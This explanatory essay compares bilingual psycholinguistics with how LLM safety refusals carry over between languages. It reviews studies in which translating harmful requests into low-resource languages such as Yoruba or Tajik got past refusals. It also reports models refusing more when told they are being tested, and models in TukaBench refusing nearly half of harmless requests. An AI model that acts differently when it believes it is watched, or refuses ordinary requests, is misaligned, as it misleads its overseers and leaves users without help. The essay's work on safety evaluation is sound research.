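# What research on the bilingual lexicon predicts about safety training carrying over between languages

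## Two vocabularies, one mind: the background

The bilingual lexicon is the set of words that a speaker of two languages holds in memory, together with the links from those words to their meanings. *Towards a distributed connectionist account of cognates and interlingual homographs* estimates that about half of the world's people speak more than one language. Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, have worked for decades on how two vocabularies fit together in one mind. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn to refuse harmful requests mostly through training in English, but people use them in hundreds of languages. What a bilingual learns in one language is sometimes only partly available in the other. If the same is true of a model's safety training, research on bilinguals might help predict where that training will fail to carry over.

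### Words and meanings in two languages

Psycholinguists call a bilingual's first language L1 and the second language L2. The labels are a little misleading, because which language is stronger matters more than which came first. Suarez and Beato (2021), in *The Role of Language Proficiency in False Memory*, review experiments in which people study a list such as *hot*, *ice*, *snow* and *winter*, and later believe that they also saw *cold*, which was not on it. People make this mistake when the listed words bring their shared meaning to mind, and they usually make it more often in L1. But one group of Spanish speakers in the United States, who used English for most of their work and social life, falsely recognised 70% of such words in English and only 52% in Spanish. Suarez and Beato conclude that L1 is best read as the dominant, or stronger, language and L2 as the non-dominant one.

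The English word *man* and the Spanish word *hombre* are translation equivalents, meaning that people normally use each to translate the other. They look and sound different but mean roughly the same thing. Psycholinguists therefore separate the word level, which is memory for the forms of words in each language, from the concept level, which is memory for what the words mean. A Spanish–English bilingual has separate entries for *man* and *hombre* at the word level but, on most accounts, a single concept for both.

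Early researchers asked whether bilinguals have one memory system or two, but never settled the question. Kroll and Tokowicz argue in *Models of Bilingual Representation and Processing* that the question was badly put, since the answer can differ for spelling, sound and meaning. If bilinguals store word forms separately for each language but share concepts between them, that would explain why the early experiments disagreed. The two languages would look independent in tasks that depend on word forms and joined in tasks that depend on meaning.

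*From form to meaning* (1999) reports an experiment that separates the effects of a word's form from those of its meaning. Bilinguals in English and Spanish saw pairs of words and decided whether the second was the correct translation of the first. In some pairs, *man* was followed not by *hombre* but by *hambre* ("hunger"), which looks similar, or *mujer* ("woman"), which is related only in meaning. The less fluent bilinguals had more trouble with lookalikes such as *hambre*, and the more fluent ones with words related in meaning, such as *mujer*. People seem to rely on how words look when they know a language poorly and on what they mean when they know it well. Ramoo, in *Bilingual Language Processing*, summarises the best-known account of this shift, the Revised Hierarchical Model, in which words in the first language have stronger links to concepts than words in the second.

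Although the two languages have separate word forms, much research suggests that words from both become active when a bilingual looks for a word in either one. For example, *angel* means a heavenly being in English and an insect's sting in Dutch, and a Dutch-English bilingual who reads it may activate both words. Some researchers therefore prefer to speak of a single lexicon holding the words of both languages. Whether there is one list of forms or two matters little for the comparison with models, which depends on the fact that different forms can lead to the same meaning, some more reliably than others.

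### How a model acquires its languages and its rules

The first stage of training a language model is pretraining, in which the model processes an enormous quantity of text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and learns to predict each next token. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve these predictions. Nobody gives the model a dictionary or tells it which words are translations of each other. The model's ability in Swahili after pretraining comes from Swahili text and from what it can carry over from other languages.

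Most of the training text is English. Developers rarely publish the proportions, so Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated them by having each model write 100,000 passages without a prompt and counting the languages. English made up 92.3% of Llama 3.1's output, 74.9% of Gemma 3's and 73.4% of Qwen 3's, compared with 43.0% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. The method assumes that a model's unprompted writing has the same mix of languages as its training text. For Llama 2, the estimated ranking of languages agreed fairly well with the one its developers published (a rank correlation of about 0.8), so the figures are probably good enough to show the imbalance, if not its exact size.

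The imbalance shows in the models' mathematics scores. On the same school problems, a small version of Llama 3.1 solved 78.8% in English and 54.8% in Swahili, while a larger Gemma 3 model solved 96.0% in English and 84.4% in Swahili. By most definitions, Swahili is a low-resource language, meaning that it has little digital text and therefore makes up little of the training data. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, set the threshold at 0.1% of Common Crawl, which puts Swahili, Yoruba and Burmese below it. That threshold is a convention, and Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, count Swahili as a middling case because it has a wider range of datasets than Hausa.

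A model that has only been pretrained will continue almost any text, harmful or not. Safety training comes later and teaches it to refuse harmful requests and follow stated values. Developers can pair harmful requests with good refusals and train the model to produce similar answers. They can also have a human rater, or another model working from written principles, compare two answers to the same request, and then train the model to give the preferred kind more often.

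With either method, the model has to generalise from examples. Suppose that a thousand English requests for help with poisoning someone each come with a refusal. These examples fit the rule "refuse when a person wants to cause harm", but they fit the rule "refuse when certain English words appear" almost as well. Nothing in the examples forces the model to learn the rule about harm, and only that rule would lead it to refuse the same request in another language.

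Few developers do safety training in many languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and describes methods and tests built mainly for well-resourced languages, especially English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) looked at 24 top-ranking models with technical reports. Twenty of the models supported a wide range of languages, but only five of the reports mentioned safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. According to *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025), Llama 3 had safety tuning for eight languages, only two of them, Hindi and Thai, from outside Europe.

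Safety data in languages other than English, where it exists, often includes less original writing than its label suggests. Onuoha and colleagues separately examined the Hausa, Swahili and French portions of 20 datasets. They found that some material labelled "native-authored" had been machine-translated from English, and they found nothing originally written in Hausa or Swahili on self-harm or sexual content. A model trained on such data still gets much of its Hausa safety training from English, through translation.

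Developers mostly rely on cross-lingual transfer, the effect that training in one language has on behaviour in another. Transfer can be complete, partial or absent, and results so far are uneven. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) translated harmful requests into dozens of languages and found that some open models became much easier to misuse, while others resisted misuse about as well as in English.

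### The comparison and what it assumes

The parallel between bilinguals and models can be set out in four lines.

| In a bilingual person | In a language model | What the match takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| First language (L1) | English | One language dominates the training text |
| Second language (L2) | A thinly represented language, such as Swahili | The model does learn the language, only less well |
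| Exposure through hearing, reading and speaking | Amount of text in the language | Text alone can build links from words to meanings |
| A response tied to a concept | A refusal | The model refuses because of what a request means |

The table is a working hypothesis, and any line of it could be wrong. Treating English as the L1 fits Llama 3.1 well and Qwen 3 less well, since Takase and Honda put Chinese at 22.8% of the text for Qwen 3. An earlier Qwen model did slightly better on the mathematics problems, averaged over eleven languages, when it reasoned in Chinese than when it reasoned in English. Qwen looks more like a bilingual with two strong languages than like an English speaker who took some Chinese classes. The table also leaves out some differences between people and models, such as the fact that a child learns the word *dog* around real dogs.

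The match between a refusal and a response tied to a concept is the weakest of the four. It is also the most important, because most of the research on how bilinguals reach meaning applies only if a model refuses because of what a request means rather than how it is worded.

### One request in two languages

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to poison another person, first in English and then in Swahili. If the chatbot handles the English request correctly, the words lead to the idea of deliberate harm, and that idea triggers a refusal. If the two languages share a concept level, the Swahili words should lead to the same idea by a separate route and trigger a refusal too, even though the chatbot's training included no refusals in Swahili.

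Safety training in one language could fail to protect a model in another for three reasons. The model may not understand the request. It may understand the request and still not refuse. Or the rule it learned may be tied to the wording of requests rather than their meaning, which leaves the two languages nothing to share. A hotel clerk taught in English never to give out a guest's room number could fail in the same ways when she takes a call in a language she half knows. She might miss what the caller wants, she might understand it without the rule coming to mind, or she might only ever have learned to say no when she hears the English words "room number".

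A model can look safe because it fails to understand a request. If it understands nothing, it gives a useless answer, which graders will usually mark as harmless. The greater danger is that the model understands enough to answer but misses the part that made the request harmful.

In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), a user makes a harmful request and points the model to a web page that would help with it, and the model decides whether to open the page before it answers. When the request was in Igbo, Swahili, Lao or Haitian Creole, the four smallest models opened the page in 92.1% of cases, compared with 61.7% in English. Once they had opened it, however, they gave a harmful answer less often, 52.7% of the time against 64.3% in English. The drop came mainly on requests that the models had failed to understand, and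 most of the harmless answers audited in these languages were unusable. A low rate of harmful answers in a language the model handles poorly is therefore weak evidence of safety unless someone has checked that the model understood the requests.

A model that answers a harmful request may have failed to detect the harm, or may have detected it and answered anyway. Aziz and colleagues point out that these cases look the same from the outside, so they examined the internal activity of three mid-sized open models. They found a pattern that separates harmful from harmless requests in well-resourced languages. The same pattern separated them in low-resource languages, even in many cases where the model went on to comply, but the signal was weaker and so less likely to reach the level associated with refusal. This suggests that, at least in these three models, much of the loss of safety happens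 after the model has detected the harm.

A rule that isn't tied to meaning should also misfire in English, on harmless sentences that contain alarming words. Models in *TukaBench* (2026), a set of tests for African languages, often refused close to half of the harmless requests, both in English and in the African languages. This suggests that they may react to unsafe-looking words more than to what the user is asking. The pattern somewhat resembles the way the less fluent bilinguals stumbled over *hambre*, though that comparison is an untested inference.

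*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) offers more direct evidence. It reports that requests in low-resource languages connect only weakly to the internal patterns that mark harm in English, whether the requests are translated literally or adapted to local culture. The evidence is correlational, and it fits poorly with what Aziz and colleagues found. The connection might also be weak simply because the models understood the requests poorly.

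The three failures probably need different repairs. More Swahili text should help a model that does not understand Swahili, but it would do much less for a model that understands the request and does not refuse. For that model, a lower threshold for refusing might be enough. If the rule covered only English words, developers would have to teach it again, with examples varied enough that no rule about wording alone would fit them.

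### Five predictions

Research on bilinguals suggests five predictions about where safety training will and will not carry over between languages. Each prediction is an extrapolation from people to machines.

- Shared-meaning prediction: a rule attached to a concept, and not to words, should hold in every language that reaches the concept.
- Exposure prediction: protection should weaken as the model's experience of a language falls, because its words reach concepts less reliably.
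- Direction prediction: transfer from a strong language to a weak one should differ in size from transfer the other way.
- Concept-type prediction: rules about concrete, internationally similar things should carry over better than rules about abstract or culture-bound ones.
- Norm-access prediction: moral and social norms learned in one language should weigh less on judgements made in another.

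## How refusal rates differ between languages

The most direct test of whether safety training carries over between languages is to give a model the same harmful requests in several languages and count the refusals. Researchers often report the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers. Lemofouet and colleagues recount that in 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach got past GPT-4's refusals up to 79% of the time by translating requests into low-resource languages, compared with less than 15% for well-resourced ones. Deng and colleagues found in the same year that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in well-resourced ones.

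Later measurements cover more languages and many more models, and their results are less consistent. Small open models still show a very large gap between languages. Commercial models show a smaller one, and some of them do worst in English.

### Small open models

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested three open models on 572 harmful requests in each of 14 languages. They used Google Translate to translate the English requests into the other 13 languages, and translated the answers back into English. An automatic classifier, WildGuard, then labelled each answer as refusal or compliance. The table gives the compliance rates in per cent, ordered from lowest to highest for Llama.

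| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| French | 2.3 | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Spanish | 2.4 | 8.7 | 2.6 |
| Italian | 2.6 | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Dutch | 3.0 | 16.1 | 1.7 |
| German | 3.5 | 13.5 | 1.4 |
| Russian | 3.8 | 9.6 | 2.6 |
| Arabic | 6.1 | 16.3 | 3.8 |
| Polish | 9.1 | 12.4 | 2.4 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
| Chinese | 11.9 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
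| Japanese | 25.0 | 22.2 | 5.4 |
| Korean | 29.2 | 23.4 | 7.9 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 74.0 | 56.6 |

Llama answered about 11 of the 572 requests in English and about 474 in Yoruba. Gemma answered about two in English and more than half in Yoruba. Most of the differences between the European languages are too small to matter, since chance alone can move a rate near 10% by two or three points in a sample of this size.

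Yoruba is the only clearly low-resource language in the table, so its rates might have been specific to Yoruba. To test this, Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, translated the same requests into Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and checked the translations by hand. Qwen 2.5 14B, a larger relative of the Qwen model in the table, complied with 4.9% of requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

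These rates follow the languages' digital resources quite closely. On a common 0-to-5 scale, English is in class 5, Belarusian in class 3, Yoruba in class 2, and Bashkir and Tajik in class 1. The number of speakers is a much worse guide. Yoruba has 47 million native speakers, but Belarusian has only about 5 million. Being related to a bigger language doesn't guarantee protection. Belarusian is close to Russian and did fairly well, but Tajik is largely intelligible to Persian speakers and had the highest rate. Tajik's Cyrillic alphabet may keep a model from using the resemblance, though nobody has tested that explanation.

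*SomaliBench Eval* (2026) tested four small models on 100 requests in English and Somali. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both refused all 100 in English, but in Somali Llama refused 7 and Gemma refused 60, a difference that testing only in English would have missed. Refusals fell from 96 in English to 25 in Somali for Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 83 to 5 for Aya 23 8B. The three models that also appear in the table above rank in the same order in Somali as in Yoruba, with Gemma safest and Llama least safe.

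Aziz and colleagues tested whether models refuse less in low-resource languages only because they follow all instructions badly there. They measured refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately in 23 languages. In languages with fewer resources, the models refused fewer harmful requests and still answered harmless ones. This suggests that refusal in particular weakens, although a model can answer a harmless request without answering it well.

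Two newer open models behaved differently in the experiment by Nawal and colleagues in which models could open a web page before answering. Gemma 4 31B gave a harmful answer without opening the page for between 1.7% and 24.5% of harmful requests, depending on the language, and did so most often in Igbo. Every harmful answer from Qwen 3.5 27B, a model of similar size, came after it had opened the page, in all seven languages.

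### Where the amount of text is a poor guide

In outline, the rates fit the exposure prediction, but several of them don't fit a ranking by amount of text.

Japanese and Korean on Llama are the clearest case where compliance doesn't follow the amount of text online. Japanese has many times as much online text as Thai, yet Llama complied with 25.0% of requests in Japanese and 10.0% in Thai. Part of the reason may be that Llama 3's safety tuning included Thai but neither Japanese nor Korean. This can't fully explain the difference, because the tuning also left out Arabic, and Llama complied with only 6.1% of Arabic requests. Japanese and Korean also had the highest compliance rates after Yoruba on Qwen and Gemma. Since models from three different companies show the same pattern, the cause may be something else they shared, such as the translated requests or how WildGuard handled the answers.

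Qwen 2.5 complied with 14.9% of requests in Chinese, compared with 9.6% in English, Italian and Russian, even though Chinese seems to be a second strong language for Qwen models. Compliance presumably depends on how much safety training a model received in each language, as well as how much text in that language it was trained on.

*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) compares refusal rates in English and five Indian languages. Gemma 3 27B refused more harmful requests in Telugu (91.5%) and Kannada (93.0%) than in English (71.9%), while Qwen 3 32B refused fewer in Telugu (66.8%) and Kannada (63.8%) than in English (80.9%). Qwen's lower rate in Kannada therefore can't be explained by the language alone. Sarvam-M, an Indian model, varied little, with rates between 76.9% and 82.4% in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. Gemma's higher rates may not mean that it is safer in Telugu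 and Kannada, because a model that is unsure of a language might refuse more requests of every kind, and a test made up only of harmful requests can't detect that.

### Commercial models

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of commercial models. It tested 16 models from five families at several randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration received 315 requests in each of ten languages, ten times over, which produced 1.9 million responses. Averaged over all languages, the share of unsafe responses was 2.3–4.4% for Claude, 2.9–3.0% for DeepSeek, 4.2–6.6% for GPT, 3.5–11.8% for Gemini and 5.3–28.1% for Grok.

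English was the least safe language in 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 of Grok's, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Claude's five. Grok gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models more often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as expected from the 2023 findings.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok only looked safer in Bengali because it had misunderstood the requests. They found misunderstanding in just 2.2% of its responses, and after they corrected for it, English was still six to nine percentage points worse than every low-resource language. They also ran a second, differently built set of requests and again found 22 configurations that did worst in English, this time out of 53, though eight GPT configurations had replaced eight Grok ones. The reversal seems real, but which models show it depends partly on the test.

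Zhang and colleagues offer no mechanism for the reversal, but they suggest that developers may have aimed for different balances between helpfulness and safety. Grok's rates were lower in Bengali than in English. A model that refuses little in English has little protection to lose in other languages, but that would explain equal rates, not lower ones.

A raw failure rate mixes the caution of the model with the difficulty of the requests and of the language. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues borrowed item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. Their equation for the probability of a safe response is:

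P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The first bracket describes the model, where θ is its general safety and δ adjusts for how it does in the given language. The second bracket describes the difficulty, where β is how hard the request is to handle safely in English, γ is the difficulty the language adds to every request, and τ is the difficulty it adds to this request specifically. α measures how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

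After adjusting for each language's general effect, 44% of requests were still harder to handle safely in Javanese than in English, compared with 34% in Swahili and 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Two languages can therefore have similar averages even though quite different requests get through in each. Low-resource languages also produced more borderline cases, in which the same model refused a request on some tries and answered it on others. A user who keeps asking is thus more likely to get an answer than a rate based on single tries suggests.

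Zhang and colleagues mostly tested cheaper models that are now outdated, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Said and Sani (2025) tested three of the strongest models of late 2025, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, in English and Hausa. They wrote requests about West African threats instead of translating an American test, and across 1,440 trials they did not find a simple loss of safety in Hausa. *LSR* (2026) found a large drop in refusals in a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which refused about 90% of harmful requests in English and about 40% in Hausa. It used only 14 requests per language, so a single answer changes a rate by about seven points. That drop is probably more than chance, but the differences it reports among Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala could easily be noise.

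The leading laboratories publish less detail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report released with Claude Fable 5.1 in September, gives the percentage of harmful requests to which the model responded without facilitating the harm. Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% without a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and 99.53% with the one used on Claude.ai. Four other recent Claude models scored between 96.34% and 97.09% without a system prompt. Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests without a system prompt and 0.34% of them on Claude.ai, so it did not get these results by refusing everything.

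These are excellent rates, but each is a single figure for Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian combined. If each language had the same number of requests, a model could reach 94.67% by responding harmlessly to 98% of requests in six languages and only about 75% in the seventh. Nothing suggests that Fable 5.1 has such a weak spot, but the pooled figure can't rule it out. All seven languages are also better represented than Swahili and Yoruba, the languages in which the small models failed.

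A test in such languages would now be informative, because the models understand them well enough that poor comprehension is no longer much of a safeguard. The Claude models listed in Anthropic's *Multilingual support* documentation score between 94.0% and 99.2% in Swahili and between 87.0% and 98.5% in Yoruba.

Singapore's AI Safety Institute led a joint testing exercise with official bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK, in which testers translated more than 6,000 requests into ten languages. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that protection against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to drop its refusals, was consistently the weakest of the safeguards tested, especially outside English.

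The Forum is an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, and its brief covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as well as cyberattacks. It leaves open whether failures outside English come from the models or from the separate filters that companies place around them. It also advises developers to report results by language rather than as one combined score, which Anthropic's system card doesn't do.

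### What the rates measure

Most of these tests translate their requests from English. Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, reviewed 43 studies and found that many relied on machine translation alone. Human translations can also contain errors. Zhang and colleagues used translations supposedly made by native speakers, and had other native speakers rate 945 of them in Chinese, Thai and Bengali. The raters judged 40 poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66. For example, one translation changed hot-wiring a car to warming it up.

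If a mistranslated request asks how to warm up a car, the test may count a harmless answer as a failure. Such errors seem to distort results for individual requests more than averages, since translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. GPT-5.2 also rated 45 of the 315 English originals as harmless or mostly harmless, and refusing those should not count in a model's favor.

Judging the answers introduces further errors. Translating an answer back into English for an automatic judge may garble a polite refusal or turn a muddled answer into fluent prose. In the Singapore-led exercise, automatic judges disagreed with human experts most in Japanese and Telugu. That exercise's set-up differed from that of Wang and colleagues, but its results are a reason not to build a theory on Llama's rate in Japanese. Automatic judges can be reliable, however. GPT-5.2, which graded the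 responses for Zhang and colleagues, agreed with human raters on whether a response was safe in 93–97% of 300 cases.

Incoherent and irrelevant replies are a more serious problem because they lower a count of harmful answers but can raise WildGuard's compliance rate, which is the share of replies that are not refusals. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) reports fewer harmful responses in isiXhosa and isiZulu than in English, but also more gibberish and unrelated replies, and suggests that poor translation may be the reason. In Afrikaans, by contrast, most models came close to their English rates.

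The 82.9% for Llama in Yoruba may therefore overstate how often a user would get dangerous help, and the low rates in isiZulu probably understate how weak the safeguards are. Ivanova's results give some idea of the size of the effect, since Qwen complied with about 24% of requests in Belarusian, but a separate measure found that only 16% of attacks succeeded. Results would be clearer if refusals, usable harmful answers and useless replies were counted separately.

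Models also refuse more when the prompt says explicitly that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* found this in every combination of model and language it studied. For Qwen 3 32B, the statement raised refusals from 80.9% to 91.5% in English and from 63.8% to 88.9% in Kannada, so the gap between the two languages shrank from 17 points to less than 3. If a model can tell that it is being tested, the test could miss most of the gap that real users would encounter.

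For most languages, there are no refusal rates to compare. The Frontier Model Forum notes that most safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. Of the datasets that Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed, 89.7% include at least one language from the best-resourced class, but only 20.5% include one from the class that contains Tajik and Bashkir, where Ivanova found the highest compliance.

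## Shared meanings in the bilingual mind

Refusal rates show that safety training often protects less well outside English, but not why. For the shared-meaning prediction to hold, a model has to refuse because of what a request means, and its languages have to lead to the same meanings. Psycholinguists have argued since the 1950s about whether a bilingual person's languages lead to the same meanings. Most now accept some version of this idea, though they disagree about how closely the meanings match.

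### Three ways to store a pair of words

In 1953 the linguist Uriel Weinreich described three ways in which a bilingual might store a word and its translation. His example, which Pavlenko (2009) revisits in *The Bilingual Mental Lexicon*, was the English *book* and the Russian *kniga*. In a compound arrangement, both words lead to a single concept. In a coordinate arrangement, each word has its own concept. In a subordinate arrangement, *kniga* leads to the concept only through the English word *book*.

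Weinreich associated the subordinate arrangement with learners, although he thought some people might become fluent while still interpreting every word through their first language. He also thought one person could store different words in different ways, a point that de Groot and Barry (1992), in *The multilingual community*, say many later studies ignored. A Russian who has used *book* for years might have a compound arrangement for it and a subordinate one for an English word she learned last week. If so, whether bilinguals share concepts between languages may depend on the pair of words.

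A bilingual with any of the three arrangements can report that *kniga* means "book", so asking people what words mean doesn't show which arrangement they have. Researchers therefore looked for tasks that should take different amounts of time depending on the arrangement.

### Translating a word and naming a picture

Potter, So and colleagues (1984), in *Lexical and conceptual representation in beginning and proficient bilinguals*, found such a pair of tasks to separate two hypotheses. Under word association, which corresponds to Weinreich's subordinate arrangement, learners link each L2 word directly to its L1 translation. Under concept mediation, which corresponds to the compound arrangement, the two words are connected only through a shared concept.

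Suppose an American student knows the French word *fourchette* ("fork"). Under word association, the student translates *fork* in one step, directly from the English word to the French one. Naming a picture of a fork in French takes longer, because the student has to go from the picture to the concept, then to *fork*, and then to *fourchette*. Under concept mediation, the student translates by going from *fork* to the concept and then to *fourchette*. Naming the picture also takes the student to the concept and then to the French word, so the two tasks should take about the same time.

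Potter and colleagues tested proficient Chinese–English bilinguals and American high school students who were not fluent in French. Both groups' response times fitted concept mediation and showed no sign of a direct link between words in the two languages. The students' result was more surprising, because one would expect beginners to reach French words through English ones.

Later experiments gave different results for beginners. Ramoo recounts that Kroll and Curley (1988) and Chen and Leung (1989) found that people with less L2 experience translated into L2 faster than they named pictures in it, as word association predicts. Results for more proficient speakers again fit concept mediation. The high school students in the 1984 study may already have passed the earliest stage. The Revised Hierarchical Model includes both kinds of link, and their strength changes with proficiency.

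Links between words in the two languages don't seem to disappear once a learner has made some progress. In *Lexical pathway from L2 to L1 activation in intermediate proficient bilinguals*, Mandarin speakers looked at pairs of English words and judged whether only one of them contained two vowels in a row, a task that requires no attention to meaning. Their brain waves differed when the Chinese translations of a pair began with the same character, although the task used only English words. Whether the English words were related in meaning made no detectable difference. The English words apparently activated their Chinese translations without much help from concepts.

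De Groot and Barry point out that the method used by Potter and colleagues works only for things that an experimenter can draw. Consent and deception are harder to draw than a fork.

### Does a word in one language speed up the other?

In semantic priming, people recognise *nurse* faster after reading *doctor* than after reading an unrelated word. The usual explanation is that activity spreads from one concept to related ones. If reading *doctor* also speeds up recognition of the Spanish word for nurse, the two languages presumably share a network of concepts.

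Readers may also respond faster because they guess what is coming, or because they notice after reading both words that the two are related. De Groot and Barry introduce two studies that tried to rule out these explanations and reached opposite conclusions. Tzelgov and Eben-Ezra led Hebrew–English bilinguals to expect the second word in one language and sometimes showed it in the other. The first word still sped up the response, even when the second followed too soon for much guessing, so the researchers concluded that translations share a concept.

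Keatley and de Gelder instead made Dutch–French bilinguals respond before a deadline, so that they had no time to relate the two words after reading them. Related words still primed each other within a language, but not across languages. Keatley and de Gelder concluded that the meanings were stored separately, but softened this claim after finding that a word still primed its own translation under the same deadline. De Groot and Barry suggest that both studies may be right, for different bilinguals or different words.

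Later work mostly favoured the view that a bilingual's two languages share meanings. Kroll and Tokowicz describe experiments in which people named a picture while ignoring a printed word. A word related in meaning to the picture's name interfered with naming, whichever of the two languages the word was in. *Understanding bilingual memory*, published by French and Jacquet in 2004, reported general agreement that the two languages share the concept level.

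French and Jacquet found the evidence for separate word stores less convincing. Reading the French word *chien* in a list does not make people faster to recognise *dog* in a later list, and many researchers had taken this as a sign of two stores. French and Jacquet reply that synonyms within one language don't produce this speed-up either, and nobody concludes that each synonym belongs to a different store.

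### Meanings made of features

Annette de Groot's Distributed Feature Model represents a concept as a set of features, such as "male" and "parent" for *father*. Both languages use the same pool of features, so two words can share part of a meaning. The Dutch *vader* activates nearly the same set as *father*, but other translation pairs share fewer features. De Groot expected abstract words to share fewer than concrete ones.

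The model predicts that people will translate faster between words that share more features, and Kroll and Tokowicz report several experiments whose results fit this prediction. In another study they describe, Dutch–English bilinguals rated how similar translation equivalents were in meaning. Words with several possible translations received lower ratings than words with only one, and in a related experiment people took longer to translate the words with several. Kroll and Tokowicz conclude that a bilingual can have almost identical concepts for some pairs of words and different ones for others.

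### Activation first, response second

Responding to a word involves more than reaching its concept. In *The architecture of the bilingual word recognition system*, Dijkstra and van Heuven (2002) extend their earlier Bilingual Interactive Activation model into BIA+, which has one part that identifies words and another that determines how to respond to them.

In the model, when a Dutch–English bilingual reads a word, its letters activate every word they resemble in both languages. The more often the reader has met a word, the sooner it becomes active. The activated words then activate their sounds and meanings. A tag marks each word as Dutch or English, but it becomes available too late to stop the other language's words from becoming active. The decision system uses this activity to select a response that suits the task. It can change how much evidence a response requires or which kind of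 evidence it uses, but it cannot raise or lower the activity of a word or a language.

The evidence that both languages become active is good. Dutch–English bilinguals recognise an English word more slowly when many Dutch words look like it, but people who know only English do not. In another experiment, native Dutch speakers had to press a button whenever they saw a Dutch word. They missed about a quarter of the rarer Dutch words that were also English words. In *On the temporal delay assumption and the impact of non-linguistic context effects*, Brysbaert, Van Wijnendaele and Duyck have reservations about parts of BIA+ but agree that the idea of separate word stores is "intuitively appealing – but wrong".

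An experiment from 2000 best illustrates the separate decision stage. Dutch–English bilinguals judged whether letter strings were English words. At first the list contained only English words and nonsense strings, and people responded to words that exist in both languages as fast as to other English words. Then the experimenters added purely Dutch words, which required the answer "no". Responses to words that exist in both languages clearly slowed, but responses to ordinary English words hardly changed, going from 581 to 592 milliseconds.

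Dijkstra and van Heuven argue that the words activated the same readings, including the Dutch ones, in both halves of the experiment, and that only the learned response changed. The Dutch readings did not interfere until participants learned to answer "no" to Dutch words. After that, the same letters prompted both answers.

This explanation came after the results. Dijkstra and van Heuven had a working computer version only of the part that handles spelling, and they described the parts for meaning and decision in words. The case for a separate decision stage therefore rests on how well it explains such experiments, and other models in which the task changes the activity itself may also explain some of them.

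### Shared meaning in brain scans

Brain scans provide evidence that doesn't depend on response times. *Convergent Cortical Representation of Semantic Processing in Bilinguals* (1999) compared brain activity when people judged the meanings of words with activity when they judged other features of them. Judging meaning produced more activity in the same frontal regions in Spanish and English, and a direct comparison of the two languages found no difference.

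*Intraoperative Brain Mapping in Multilingual Patients* notes that that study had only eight participants and that imaging studies of this question have produced very divergent results. Using the same brain region is also weak evidence that two languages share concepts, because each point in a scan covers a very large number of brain cells, and the languages could use different cells within it.

A stricter test trains a computer program to recognise brain activity in one language and then tests it on the other. *Neural overlap of L1 and L2 semantic representations across visual and auditory modalities* reviews studies in which such programs identified words across languages better than chance, whether people read the words silently or heard them. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Common Neural System for Sentence and Picture Comprehension Across Languages*, extended the approach to sentences.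 In their study, 32 Chinese–Japanese bilinguals saw Chinese sentences, Japanese sentences or pictures, and judged whether two in a row belonged to the same event. Hu and colleagues report a common neural system for all three.

Two studies from 2026 show more precisely what a bilingual's languages share. The Gallant Lab scanned English–Chinese bilinguals as they read stories in both languages (*Bilingual language processing relies on shared semantic representations that are modulated by each language*, 2026). Their brains represented meanings in largely the same way in both, with finer differences that depended systematically on the language. *Bilingual brains use a shared neural map to translate meaning across languages* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study of individual brain cells. Each language had its own pattern of active cells, but the relations between meanings were the same. If the pattern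 for *dog* is closer to that for *wolf* than to that for *spoon* in one language, the same should be true in the other.

The study of brain cells complicates the shared-meaning prediction. If different patterns of cells stand for the same meaning, a response linked to one pattern would carry over to another only if the brain had some way of matching them. This is an inference from the finding, as the experiment did not test learned responses.

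### Cups, glasses and *stakany*

Pavlenko thinks that much of the research on shared concepts never measured concepts. Experimenters took a fast response as a sign of a strong link between two words, and a strong link as a sign of shared meaning. She accepts the first inference but not the second, because a link can also be strong when the words look alike, the speaker is proficient, or the speaker has often used the two words together. Professional interpreters may translate quickly between words whose meanings only partly match, while beginners may be slow even with exact equivalents.

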